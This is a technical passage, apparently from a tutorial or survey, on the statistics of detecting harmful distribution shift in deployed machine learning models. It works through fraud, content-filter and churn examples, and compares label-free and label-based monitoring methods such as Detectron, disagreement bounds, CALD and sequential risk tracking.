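A detector can raise an alarm at a shift that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and stay silent during one that ruins it. To see when a shift does harm, suppose first that P(Y|X) stays the same. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x in the source and deployment data, and let e(x) be the model's error rate on that input. Then

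change in error = Σₓ (q(x) − p(x)) · e(x)

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral over probability densities. Mohri's *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* gives a version for any measure of loss. Each input contributes the change in its frequency times the model's error rate on it, so inputs that the model always gets right contribute nothing. The changes in frequency sum to zero, so a shift of this kind cannot harm a model with the same error rate on every input.

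### A large harmless shift and a small harmful one

Suppose a bank's fraud model is wrong on 1% of shop payments and 21% of online payments. In the source data, 90% of payments are in shops, so the model's overall error is 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 21% = 3%. The table compares three shifts. In the first, customers start paying in shops by phone instead of by card, which doesn't change the model's accuracy.

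| Change | Total variation distance | Best accuracy at telling new from old | Model's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones rise from 10% to 70% of shop payments | 54% | 77% | 3% |
| Online payments rise from 10% to 20% | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Online payments fall from 10% to 5% | 5% | 52.5% | 2% |

The switch to phones is by far the largest shift, and it is harmless. With 200 test inputs, a good classifier trained to tell new payments from old would detect it almost every time, but would detect the harmful rise in online payments only about 41% of the time. The fall in online payments could also set off an alarm, even though it makes the model more accurate.

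The size of a shift does limit the harm it can do while P(Y|X) stays the same:

change in error ≤ TV · (highest error rate − lowest error rate)

In the worst case, the shift moves a share of inputs equal to the total variation distance (TV) from those with the lowest error rate to those with the highest. For the switch to phones, TV is 54% and the lowest and highest error rates are 20 percentage points apart, so the overall error rate can rise by at most 10.8 points, but it actually stays the same. Mohri derives a similar but looser limit and asks whether it is informative.

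If P(Y|X) changes too, the change in error has a second part:

change in error = Σₓ (q(x) − p(x)) · e(x) + Σₓ q(x) · (e_new(x) − e(x))

In the content filter example, the ban on drug posts left the first sum at zero. The filter's error rate on drug posts rose from 2% to 98%, and these posts made up 20% of traffic, so the second sum was 0.2 · 96 = 19.2 percentage points. Unlabeled inputs alone provide information about only the first sum.

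### Failing to find a difference

Even P(X) may have changed when the detector raises no alarm. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if the measured gap exceeds about 0.061, so it can miss a true gap of 0.06 about half the time. A gap of that size could arise if 6% of payments moved from small amounts to large ones. If the model is always right on small payments and always wrong on large ones, this shift raises its error rate by 6 percentage points.

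To claim that two distributions are close, an operator needs an upper limit on the gap between them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one by limiting how far the measured shares in a sample can stray from the true ones. With two samples of 1,000 payments, the errors are both at most about 0.047, with 95% confidence. If the bank measures a gap of 0.03, the true gap could therefore be as large as 0.12. To be confident that the gap is at most 0.01, the bank would need about 88,000 payments in each sample, even if it measured no gap.

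How much reassurance silence gives depends on the detector's power. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the share of payments above 40 euros has risen from 50% to 70%, and otherwise expects no change. Its rule for windows of 20 payments had a power of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. By Bayes' rule, silence lowers the probability of the shift from 10% to

(0.1 · 58%) / (0.1 · 58% + 0.9 · 95.9%) = 6.3%

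The rule for 100 payments has a power of 98%, so if it raises no alarm, the probability of a shift falls from 10% to about 0.2%. For pure concept drift, power equals the false-alarm rate, so the absence of an alarm leaves the probability at 10%, whatever the window size.

Many detectors have a guaranteed limit on false alarms but not on missed shifts. The method by Nguyen and colleagues, which makes a model contradict its own predictions, has a false-alarm rate of at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of source batches used to set the threshold. With α = 5% and 99 batches, the limit is 6%. This guarantee holds only if the user fixes all settings in advance. It does not cover the paper's main results, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset partly from data they knew had shifted.

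Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, when a shift is severe enough, their test statistic differs on average from its value without shift. But they report that the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it. The mechanism behind the proof appeared on nine of the ten, which helps explain why the method often works, but a silent detector still doesn't prove that there is no moderate shift.

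### Why samples cannot certify that complex inputs are the same

More data eventually give a useful upper limit on the gap for a single feature, but images or texts can require more data than anyone can collect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples.

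A small black-and-white picture shows why. With 10 by 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰. Consider two cases:

- The source and deployment pictures both come from the full set, with every picture equally likely. The total variation distance is 0.
- Somebody has split the full set at random into two halves. The source pictures come from one half and the deployment pictures from the other. The distance is 1, the largest possible.

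Suppose an operator collects a million pictures from each period. In either case, the chance that any picture occurs twice is less than one in a quadrillion. Without a repeat, both cases produce two million different pictures chosen at random, so no test can distinguish them. Yet in the second case, a model could be right about every source picture and wrong about every deployment picture, even if P(Y|X) stays the same.

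Real pictures have structure, and similar pictures usually have similar labels. Practical tests rely on such regularities. A kernel test, for example, responds mainly to differences that are broad compared with the width of its kernel. Without assumptions about the distributions, nobody can say in advance how much data the test needs to detect a change.

### A bound with a term that nobody can observe

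Ben-David and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only differences that matter to a limited class of models, such as all linear classifiers. Take any two models in the class and find the share of inputs on which they disagree. This share may differ between the source and deployment data. The largest such difference, over all pairs of models, is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence, written d below. For tasks with two labels, they prove that every model in the class satisfies

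deployment error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

Here λ is the lowest sum of source error and deployment error that any single model in the class can achieve. For the four-step proof, let f be the monitored model and h* the model that achieves λ.

1. Whenever f is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So f's deployment error is at most h*'s deployment error plus their rate of disagreement.
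2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds the rate in the source data by at most d/2.
3. When they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.
4. Adding these up gives f's source error, d/2, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

We can measure the source error with source labels, but unlabeled inputs from both periods help us estimate only d. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) calls the last term "nonestimable" and notes that measuring it usually requires at least some deployment labels.

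In the example of the content filter, the source error was 2%. People kept posting as before, so d is zero. To find λ, consider any model that judges a post by its content. The correct decision on every drug post changed with the ban, so the model is wrong about each of them either before or after it. Its error rates on drug posts therefore contribute 20 percentage points to the sum. If no model in the class is right about more than 98% of the other posts, these contribute at least another 1.6 points in each period. So λ is 23.2%, and the bound is

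2% + 0 + 23.2% = 25.2%

The filter's true error after the ban was 21.2%. The bound is correct, but the part that an operator can measure without new labels stays at 2%, and only λ reflects the harm. A simpler bound in the same paper replaces λ with the share of inputs whose correct label has changed, here 20%, and gives 22%. An operator can't measure that share from unlabeled posts either.

A large λ does not prove harm either. In the reverse case, the filter had been wrongly blocking drug posts, and the ban made blocking them correct. The bound would then be 21.2% + 0 + 23.2% = 44.4%, which is valid but far above the actual error of 2%.

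Ben-David and colleagues expect labels to differ little between domains in practice. That is plausible for the use they have in mind, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user who mostly agrees with others about what is spam. Making the same assumption for a monitor largely rules out concept drift, which may be the change its operator fears most.

The divergence is also hard to bound. With finite samples, the theorem adds a term for chance variation. For a linear classifier with ten features, 10,000 unlabeled inputs from each period and 95% confidence, that term is about 60 percentage points, and with a million inputs it is still about 7. Estimating the divergence exactly also requires finding the best classifier of a certain kind for telling the two sets apart, which is computationally infeasible for most useful classes. An imperfect classifier can underestimate the divergence, as it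 can the total variation distance. Redko and colleagues give an example of two mixed samples that a linear model failed to separate but a nonlinear one separated fairly well.

### Assumptions that do not suffice

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions would allow an algorithm to learn an accurate model from labeled source data and unlabeled deployment inputs. They examined three: that P(Y|X) is the same in both periods (covariate shift), that the divergence d is small, and that λ is small.

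The bound implies that a small d and a small λ are together sufficient. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If covariate shift holds but only one of d and λ is small, then for every algorithm and sample size there are cases in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a model that is wrong on at least half of the deployment inputs.

For covariate shift with a small divergence, their example uses points that alternate along a line. In a payments version, source payments are odd numbers of cents up to 10 euros and all genuine, while deployment payments are even numbers of cents in the same range and all fraudulent. Within each period, every amount is equally common. No amount occurs in both periods, so P(Y|X) has not changed for any amount. The available models flag every payment below some cut-off. Any range of amounts contains nearly the same share of the source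 payments as of the deployment payments, so d/2 is 0.2%. Yet a model that flags nothing has a source error of 0% and a deployment error of 100%. The harm again appears in λ, which is 100% here.

Checking the last digit would reveal this shift, but not whether the payments with even amounts are fraudulent. The source data and the new inputs would be exactly the same whether those payments were all fraudulent or all genuine. The proof uses this ambiguity. Whatever a model predicts for the new payments, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

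Garg and colleagues require that every deployment input could also have occurred in the source data. This rules out such examples, but it may not help with real samples. If only one in a million source payments were for an even amount, a source dataset of 10,000 payments would almost certainly contain none.

Under covariate shift, a model can fail for a different reason even when λ is small. Suppose all new payments come from an app that did not exist before. If they are all genuine, a model that accepts app payments could be accurate in both periods, and if they are all fraudulent, a model that blocks them could be. λ is small either way, but we cannot tell from the source data which model is right. Since d is large, a detector would at least raise an alarm.

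In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find that most of this data can be unlabeled deployment inputs, which are therefore provably useful when the assumptions hold.

Some developers try to make a model robust by training it to produce features with the same distribution in the training data and in deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the feature distributions match and the training error is small, but the deployment error is not. For example, suppose one hospital tests for kidney disease by measuring a waste product in the blood, which is high in ill patients, and another measures the kidneys' filtration rate, which is low in them. If a developer rescales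 both measurements to the same bell curve, a model trained at the first hospital will tend to classify ill patients at the second as healthy and healthy patients as ill. A detector that tests the rescaled values would find no difference between the hospitals.

### What an operator can claim while the monitor is silent

With assumptions stated openly, a silent monitor can support a limited claim about accuracy. Suppose the bank finds that 105 of 1,000 new payments were made online, compared with 10% in the source data. This difference is too small for an alarm. With 95% confidence, the true share is at most about 12.4%, so the model's error is at most

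0.876 · 1% + 0.124 · 21% = 3.5%

provided that it still errs on 1% of shop payments and 21% of online ones. That condition covers two things the monitor did not test. The relation between payments and fraud must be the same as before, and the mix of payments within each category must not have moved towards harder cases. Tests on more features could partly check the mix, but not the relation.

The bank can therefore report that its tests found no change in the share of online payments, how large a change they could have missed, and what the error would be if the error rates within each category still hold. Without that condition, it can't claim that the model's measured accuracy still applies or that its error is below 3.5% with 95% confidence. If fraudsters have found a trick that doubles the error rate on online payments to 42%, the overall error is already about 5.3%, and the monitor would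 still count 105 online payments.

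## Estimating accuracy with no labels or with a few

The bank's limit of 3.5% combined the new mix of payments with error rates from the source data. Several methods extend this idea to estimate the model's accuracy from unlabeled inputs. These inputs alone don't determine accuracy, so each method also needs an assumption about the missing labels.

### Reweighting the source errors

Importance weighting averages the model's errors on the source data, but counts each source input more or less heavily depending on how much more or less common it has become:

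deployment error = Σₓ p(x) · w(x) · e(x), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

If online payments rise from 10% to 20% of the total, each online payment in the source data counts as 2 payments and each shop payment as 0.89. With error rates of 1% for shop payments and 21% for online payments, the estimated error is 0.9 · 0.89 · 1% + 0.1 · 2 · 21% = 5%. With many features, the weights can come from a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both, a source input that it gives an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 80/20 = 4.

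This estimate is correct under covariate shift, provided every deployment input could also have occurred in the source data. Under label shift, the weights must depend on the class instead. In the blood measurement example, weighting by value gives an error of 13.7% and weighting by class gives 27.9%, so the operator has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

Large weights also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source payments came from an app that now accounts for half of all payments. Those 10 get a weight of 50 each and carry half the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 40 here, compared with 1,000 if all the payments were weighted equally.

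### Counting confident predictions

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, needs no weights. If a model classifies 90% of held-out source inputs correctly, the operator sets a confidence threshold that 10% of those inputs fall below. If 25% of deployment inputs fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The confidence score can be the highest class probability or a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are (negative entropy).

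The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their tests. They first calibrated every model on source data. Their version of importance weighting computed the weights from the model's confidence alone. In the disagreement column, the estimated error is the share of inputs on which two separately trained models give different predictions.

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
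|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, collected again or redrawn by artists | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet with blur, noise and similar faults | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates in every row, but with new subgroups they were still off by 11 to 18 points. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) found that estimates of this kind usually overstate accuracy, and overstate it by more as true accuracy falls.

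Garg and colleagues analyze a simple case in which their method is exactly right. A model adds a reliable feature, x, to a shortcut that is +1 when it points to the correct class and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The model is right when the sum is positive. In an example with invented numbers, x is spread evenly between 0.2 and 4.2. The model is then always right when the shortcut is +1, but when the shortcut is −1, it is wrong whenever x is below 1, which is 20% of the time.

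The method's threshold flags sums between −0.4 and 0.4. These occur only when the shortcut misleads and x lies between 0.6 and 1.4, which is again 20% of the cases where the shortcut misleads. The flagged inputs aren't all errors, but their number matches the number of errors however often the shortcut misleads. If the share of inputs where it misleads rises from 10% to 50%, the true error and the estimate both rise from 2% to 10%.

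The estimated error can differ from the true error when the reliable feature changes. Suppose x now ranges only from 0.2 to 1.2. Among cases with a misleading shortcut, the model gets 80% wrong, but the threshold flags only 60%. If half of all cases have a misleading shortcut, the true error is 40% and the estimate is 30%.

The method would estimate an error of 18.5% for the blood measurement, which is wrong under both covariate shift and label shift. It would still estimate the content filter's accuracy at 98% after the ban on drug posts, because the filter's confidence has not changed.

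### Training a second model to disagree

Two models that agree on all the source data can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a fraud model trained on payments of up to 1,000 euros might accept a payment of 5,000 euros, while a second model could match it on every source payment but reject everything above 1,000. If the new payments resembled the old ones, the second model could not disagree with the first on them without also making mistakes on source payments.

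Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turn this into a test called Detectron:

1. Train a second classifier to predict the source labels correctly and, as a secondary aim, to contradict the monitored model on a window of new inputs.
2. Set aside the inputs on which it succeeds, and train another classifier to contradict the model on the rest. Use up to five classifiers.
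3. Compute the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier contradicted the model.
4. Repeat this for 100 windows of unused source inputs, and raise an alarm if the new share exceeds 95% of theirs.

With m new inputs, each contradiction gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), so contradicting the model on all of them counts for less than agreeing with it on one more source input. A variant of the test also averages the classifiers' probabilities and checks whether the result is more uncertain on new inputs than on source inputs. The table compares this variant with two other tests, all with a 5% false-alarm rate.

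| Shifted data | New inputs | Class scores | Classifier telling new from old | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, collected again | 10 | 7% | 3% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, collected again | 50 | 12% | 4% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 16% | 11% | 97% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 50 | 87% | 59% | 100% |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 10 | 13% | 15% | 45% |
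| Heart patients from other health systems | 50 | 46% | 98% | 100% |

Detectron needs far fewer inputs than the other tests, though it has to train several models. All three shifts lowered the monitored model's accuracy, so these detection rates don't measure how often the test ignores a harmless shift. A second model can also contradict the original model when the original is right. If every payment of 5,000 euros is genuine, the original fraud model is right to accept them, yet a second model can contradict it just as easily as if they were fraudulent.

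Ginsberg and colleagues assume covariate shift and warn that the test can fail if the class of models is inadequate. For example, if every model in the class is a single cut-off on one feature, the source data may fix that cut-off so tightly that no second model can make different predictions from the first.

### A limit on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement to calculate an upper limit on the error. For the monitored model f and any other model h, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

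Δ(f, h) = disagreement in deployment − disagreement in the source data

Disagreeing with the correct labels is the same as being wrong. If h always gave the correct label, the discrepancy would therefore be exactly the rise in f's error. Nobody has such a model for deployment data, so Rosenfeld and Garg search for the simple classifier with the largest discrepancy they can find, which they call the critic. They then assume that the correct labels have no larger a discrepancy than the critic. With n source inputs and m deployment inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

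deployment error ≤ source error + Δ(f, critic) + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

Suppose the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 4% of source inputs and 22% of deployment inputs. With 10,000 inputs from each period and 95% confidence, the last term is 2.7 percentage points, so the limit is 5% + (22% − 4%) + 2.7% = 25.7%.

The bound by Ben-David and colleagues considered disagreements between any two models in a class. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound considers only pairs that include the monitored model, which makes it much tighter. It also replaces λ, which nobody can observe, with an assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. The evidence for it is therefore mostly experimental. They report that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time" on a wide range of image datasets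 and remained informative even when accuracy dropped by up to 70%.

Their setup also assumes that an input's correct label is the same in both periods. The ban on drug posts violates this assumption. People posted as before, so any critic disagrees with the filter equally often before and after the ban, and the critic's true discrepancy is zero. With 10,000 posts from each period, the limit on the filter's error would be around 5%, but its actual error was 21.2%.

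A newer disagreement method, D3M, is a Bayesian monitor that needs no training data once deployed. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), it reliably detects harmful shifts and rarely raises an alarm at harmless ones, but these guarantees also require assumptions. Its detection rates varied more between runs, so users have to choose its settings more carefully.

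### Predicting the model's errors

An operator can also train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. This may be easier than predicting the correct label, for instance if most errors involve one kind of customer. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such an error predictor to mark inputs on which the first model probably makes a large error. The predictor only has to rank most inputs with large errors above most of the others. Its threshold is set on labeled source data so that at most 20% of the marks there are wrong.

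Suppose the predictor correctly marks 4% of a bank's source payments as large errors and falsely marks another 1%, for a total of 5%. In deployment it marks 9%. If false marks still make up at most 1% of all payments, at least 8% are large errors, twice the 4% it caught before. The method adds margins for chance that stay valid however often the bank checks.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on false marks not becoming more common, which nobody can verify without labels. If a new payment app causes more false marks but not more fraud-model errors, the monitor may raise a false alarm. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed shifts. In pure concept drift, the share of marked payments stays the same, so the method can miss any amount of harm.

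Amoukou and colleagues compared their method, which counts marked inputs, with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the counting method found 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The averaging method found 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. In one sentence, the paper calls the 11% and 41% false-alarm rates and swaps them between the methods, but its main results and other experiments support the order given here.

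The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless shifts that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. If 100 of 1,000 shifts were harmful, a detector with the first set of figures would raise about 93 alarms, about 10 of them false. Its false-alarm rate would be 10 out of 900 harmless shifts, or 1.1%.

The two detectors' results also aren't fully comparable, because each detector had its own definition of harm. Of 7,273 simulated shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful by the number of large errors and 1,218 by the average error. In a more realistic test, Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on census data from each US state and applied them to other states and years. The counting detector found 48% of harmful shifts, while the averaging detector found 1%. Of the counting detector's alarms, 1.9% were false.

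### A change in customers or a broken table join

The methods described so far mostly assume that the recorded inputs are accurate. Leest and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't, using their example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. They simulated three events: customers becoming less active, a failed table join that recorded zero activity for a random half of customers, and both together.

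The table gives the average error of importance weighting and optimal transport in estimating the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and equals twice the number of correctly flagged customers, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number who leave. Optimal transport matches each new record to a similar labeled record from the reference data and copies its label, so it assumes that the customers' outcomes are the same as before and only their records have changed.

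| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Table join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held and badly when it didn't. When both changes occurred together, assuming the old score still applied was more accurate than using either method.

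For example, a company has 1,000 customers, of whom 200 are inactive and 800 are active. Among the inactive customers, 60% (120) leave, compared with 10% (80) of the active ones. The model flags everyone with zero recorded activity, which gives an F1 score of 2 · 120 / (200 + 200) = 0.60. Later, 600 of 1,000 customers have zero recorded activity.

If customers really have become less active, 360 of those 600 will leave, along with 40 of the other customers, and the F1 score rises to 0.72. If the join failed for half of the customers, only 200 of the 600 are really inactive and the other 400 are active. In that case, 160 of the 600 will leave, along with 40 of the other customers, and the F1 score falls to 0.40. The recorded activity is identical in both cases, so each method gives the same estimate for both: 0.72 with importance weighting and 0.40 with optimal transport.

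The failed join looks like concept drift in the recorded data. Among customers whose recorded activity is zero, the chance of leaving falls from 60% to 27% because many of them are really active. But customers with the same real activity are as likely to leave as before.

This case does not necessarily require new labels, because the service can record whether the join succeeded for each customer. Leest and colleagues use such information to reproduce the fault in the labeled reference data, for instance by setting the same share of activity values to zero, and then measure the model's performance on the altered data. They also correct for changes in the customers themselves. In their experiments, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates, but the approach works only for faults that appear in the pipeline's records.

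### How many labels a direct test needs

With labels, an operator can measure the error directly. Suppose a model's error rate in the source data is known to be 5%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 10%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The standard approximation for the number of labeled cases is

n = (1.645 · √(0.05 · 0.95) + 0.842 · √(0.10 · 0.90))² / 0.05² ≈ 150

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. Because errors come in whole numbers, an exact test needs slightly more cases. Raising an alarm at 14 or more errors among 170 cases gives a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and a power of 81%.

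These labels reveal the rise whether it comes from covariate shift, label shift, concept drift or a broken table join. Under pure concept drift, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and no labels has a power of 5%, even with a billion inputs. The labeled cases must be a random sample of deployment inputs, and smaller changes take more labels to detect. By the same formula, a rise from 5% to 7% requires about 820 labels, and a rise from 5% to 6% requires about 3,100.

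### Tracking the error as labels arrive

Those figures are for a single test, but an operator usually wants to check after every batch of labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a method that allows this. It calculates an upper limit on the source error and, after each new label, a lower limit on the average deployment error. It raises an alarm when

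lower limit in deployment > upper limit in source + tolerance

The lower limit has to hold at all times simultaneously. If the lower limit and the source limit each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method works for any measure of loss with a known maximum, such as whether a prediction is right or wrong, and makes no assumption about the kind of shift. Labels can arrive late, but the alarm will then be late too.

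One way to construct such limits is to bet on errors, as the bank did with payment amounts. Suppose the source error is known to be 5% and the operator tolerates no increase. The operator multiplies an imaginary stake by 2 after each wrong prediction and by 0.947 after each correct one, which is a fair game at an error rate of 5%. If the error is 10% from the start, the stake typically reaches 20 times its initial size after roughly 150 labels. In practice, the operator must also allow for uncertainty in the source error. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 labeled source cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points.

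Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. They counted a change as harmful if it raised the error by more than 10 percentage points. Only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although it looks the least disruptive to a person. A test for any change in the images would not have shown which changes were harmful.

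Because the method averages over all labels since monitoring began, a long good period can hide a later decline. If the error is 5% for the first 1,000 labels and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 1,000 labels to reach 10%. One solution is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any test does. False alarms will occur eventually, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a later method to the same problem and shows that larger rises in loss have shorter expected detection delays.

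### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by adding a labeling model, which guesses the correct labels of unlabeled inputs. This can be a larger model or even the monitored model itself. The method estimates the error as

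η · (guessed error on unlabeled inputs) + (true error on labeled inputs − η · guessed error on labeled inputs)

Here "guessed error" means the error measured against the labeling model's labels, and η sets how much the estimate relies on it. The two guessed errors are equal on average, so they cancel, and the estimate is correct on average however bad the labeling model is.

After the drug ban, for example, a labeling model that applies only the old rules would mark 2% of the filter's decisions as errors in both the labeled and the unlabeled posts. If moderators find a true error rate of 21% in the labeled sample, the estimate with η = 1 is 2% + 21% − 2% = 21%. The method detects the concept drift only because moderators labeled the sample.

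Zhang and colleagues prove the same kind of limit on false alarms as Podkopaev and Ramdas, without assuming anything about the shift or the quality of the labeling model, but their method needs some true labels from deployment at each step. The experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs per step, with a lenient 25% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to photographs until the true error exceeded the tolerance, at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Although the method used only one label per step, by step 760 it had used about 760 labels and 11,400 unlabeled inputs. The unlabeled inputs reduced the number of labels it needed by only about 40.

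The number of labels saved depends on how well the guessed errors match the true ones. With 15 unlabeled inputs per label and the best choice of η, a correlation of 0.5 between the two cuts the labels needed for a given precision by about 23%, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts them by about 76%. On a question-answering task, the alarm came after 509 steps on average with the weakest labeling model and 450 with the strongest. After the drug ban, a labeling model that applied the old rules perfectly would cut the labels the platform needs by only about 4%.

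## How often detectors miss harmful shifts and flag harmless ones

An operator who cannot label new inputs every week may use a detector that needs no labels to decide when labeling is worth paying for. How well this works depends on how often the detector flags harmful shifts and how often it ignores harmless ones. Researchers need labels to measure either rate, because they must check whether each shift lowered accuracy. Many comparisons of detectors skip this check and count an alarm as correct whenever the inputs have changed.

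### Fourteen shifts with known effects on accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues measured both rates when they compared CALD, their detector that makes a model contradict its own predictions, with 15 standard detectors. They used 14 shifted datasets, including bank customers, heart patients, tissue images and online comments. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which seven of the 14 did. They tested the detectors on batches of 128 inputs and set each detector to raise an alarm on 5% of batches without a shift.

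The table gives the lowest and highest rates for some of the detectors, and the average over the seven shifts of each kind. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the source data. GradOrth uses an input's gradients, which indicate how training on that input would change the network's weights.

| Detector | Alarms at harmful shifts | Average | Silence at harmless shifts | Average |
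|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 68–100% | 94% | 0–66% | 17% |
| Class scores | 61–100% | 88% | 0–76% | 47% |
| Model's confidence | 74–100% | 95% | 0–78% | 45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 40–100% | 65% | 5–92% | 61% |
| GradOrth | 23–100% | 76% | 2–86% | 64% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 19–100% | 77% | 0–100% | 47% |
| CALD on TabICL | 71–100% | 95% | 0–100% | 57% |

Maximum mean discrepancy caught most of the harm, but it also flagged nearly everything else, including every batch from five of the seven harmless shifts. In Adult Income, a dataset for predicting earnings from census records, the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 standard detectors still raised an alarm on every batch. CALD raised none.

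Some detectors also missed severe drops in accuracy. On Covertype, a dataset about forests, accuracy fell by 83.5 points, but a detector based on an "energy" score, computed from the network's raw outputs, raised an alarm on only half of the batches.

If one shift in five is harmful and the averages in the table apply, the test on class scores would raise an alarm at about 18 of the 20 harmful shifts in every 100 and 43 of the 80 harmless ones. About 29% of its alarms would be for harmful shifts, compared with 22% for maximum mean discrepancy and 36% for CALD on TabICL. An operator who picked shifts to investigate at random would find a harmful one 20% of the time.

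Seven shifts of each kind are too few to determine these rates precisely. Nguyen and colleagues repeated every test ten times, but this only makes the figures for each dataset more reliable. Even if a detector caught all seven harmful shifts, and these were a random sample of the harmful shifts an operator might meet, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 35%.

### How CALD works and where it fails

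TabPFN and TabICL, the two models that CALD monitors here, learned from millions of artificial datasets. A user gives them a table of labeled examples along with the new inputs, and they make predictions without further training. CALD then works as follows:

1. Set aside some labeled source examples, called anchors.
2. Train the last layers of the model for 50 small steps with two aims: to label the anchors correctly and to contradict its original predictions on the new batch.
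3. Measure the loss that remains on the anchors.
4. Do the same with 50 batches of source inputs in place of the new batch. Raise an alarm if the new batch leaves a lower loss than about 95% of them did.

A low loss is a warning sign because the two aims conflict on familiar inputs. Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on the anchors, which is the direction in which this loss rises fastest, and gₑ the gradient for the second aim. In a training step of size η,

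change in anchor loss ≈ −η · ‖gₐ‖² − η · (gₐ · gₑ)

If the new inputs resemble the anchors, contradicting the predictions on those inputs also worsens the answers on the anchors. The product gₐ · gₑ is then negative, so the anchor loss falls slowly. If the new inputs are unfamiliar, the two aims hardly affect each other, so the product is close to zero and the anchor loss falls faster.

But some unfamiliar inputs are harmless. A shift can change accuracy only if it affects inputs that the model sometimes gets wrong, whereas CALD responds to changes in any inputs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor of a model's features can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. In simulated data, they moved all inputs along the boundary between two classes, which did not affect accuracy. CALD hardly reacted to a move of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms at 2.1.

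CALD had the same difficulty on real data. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches for both models. On the credit data, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points, it raised an alarm on every batch for TabPFN and on 24% for TabICL.

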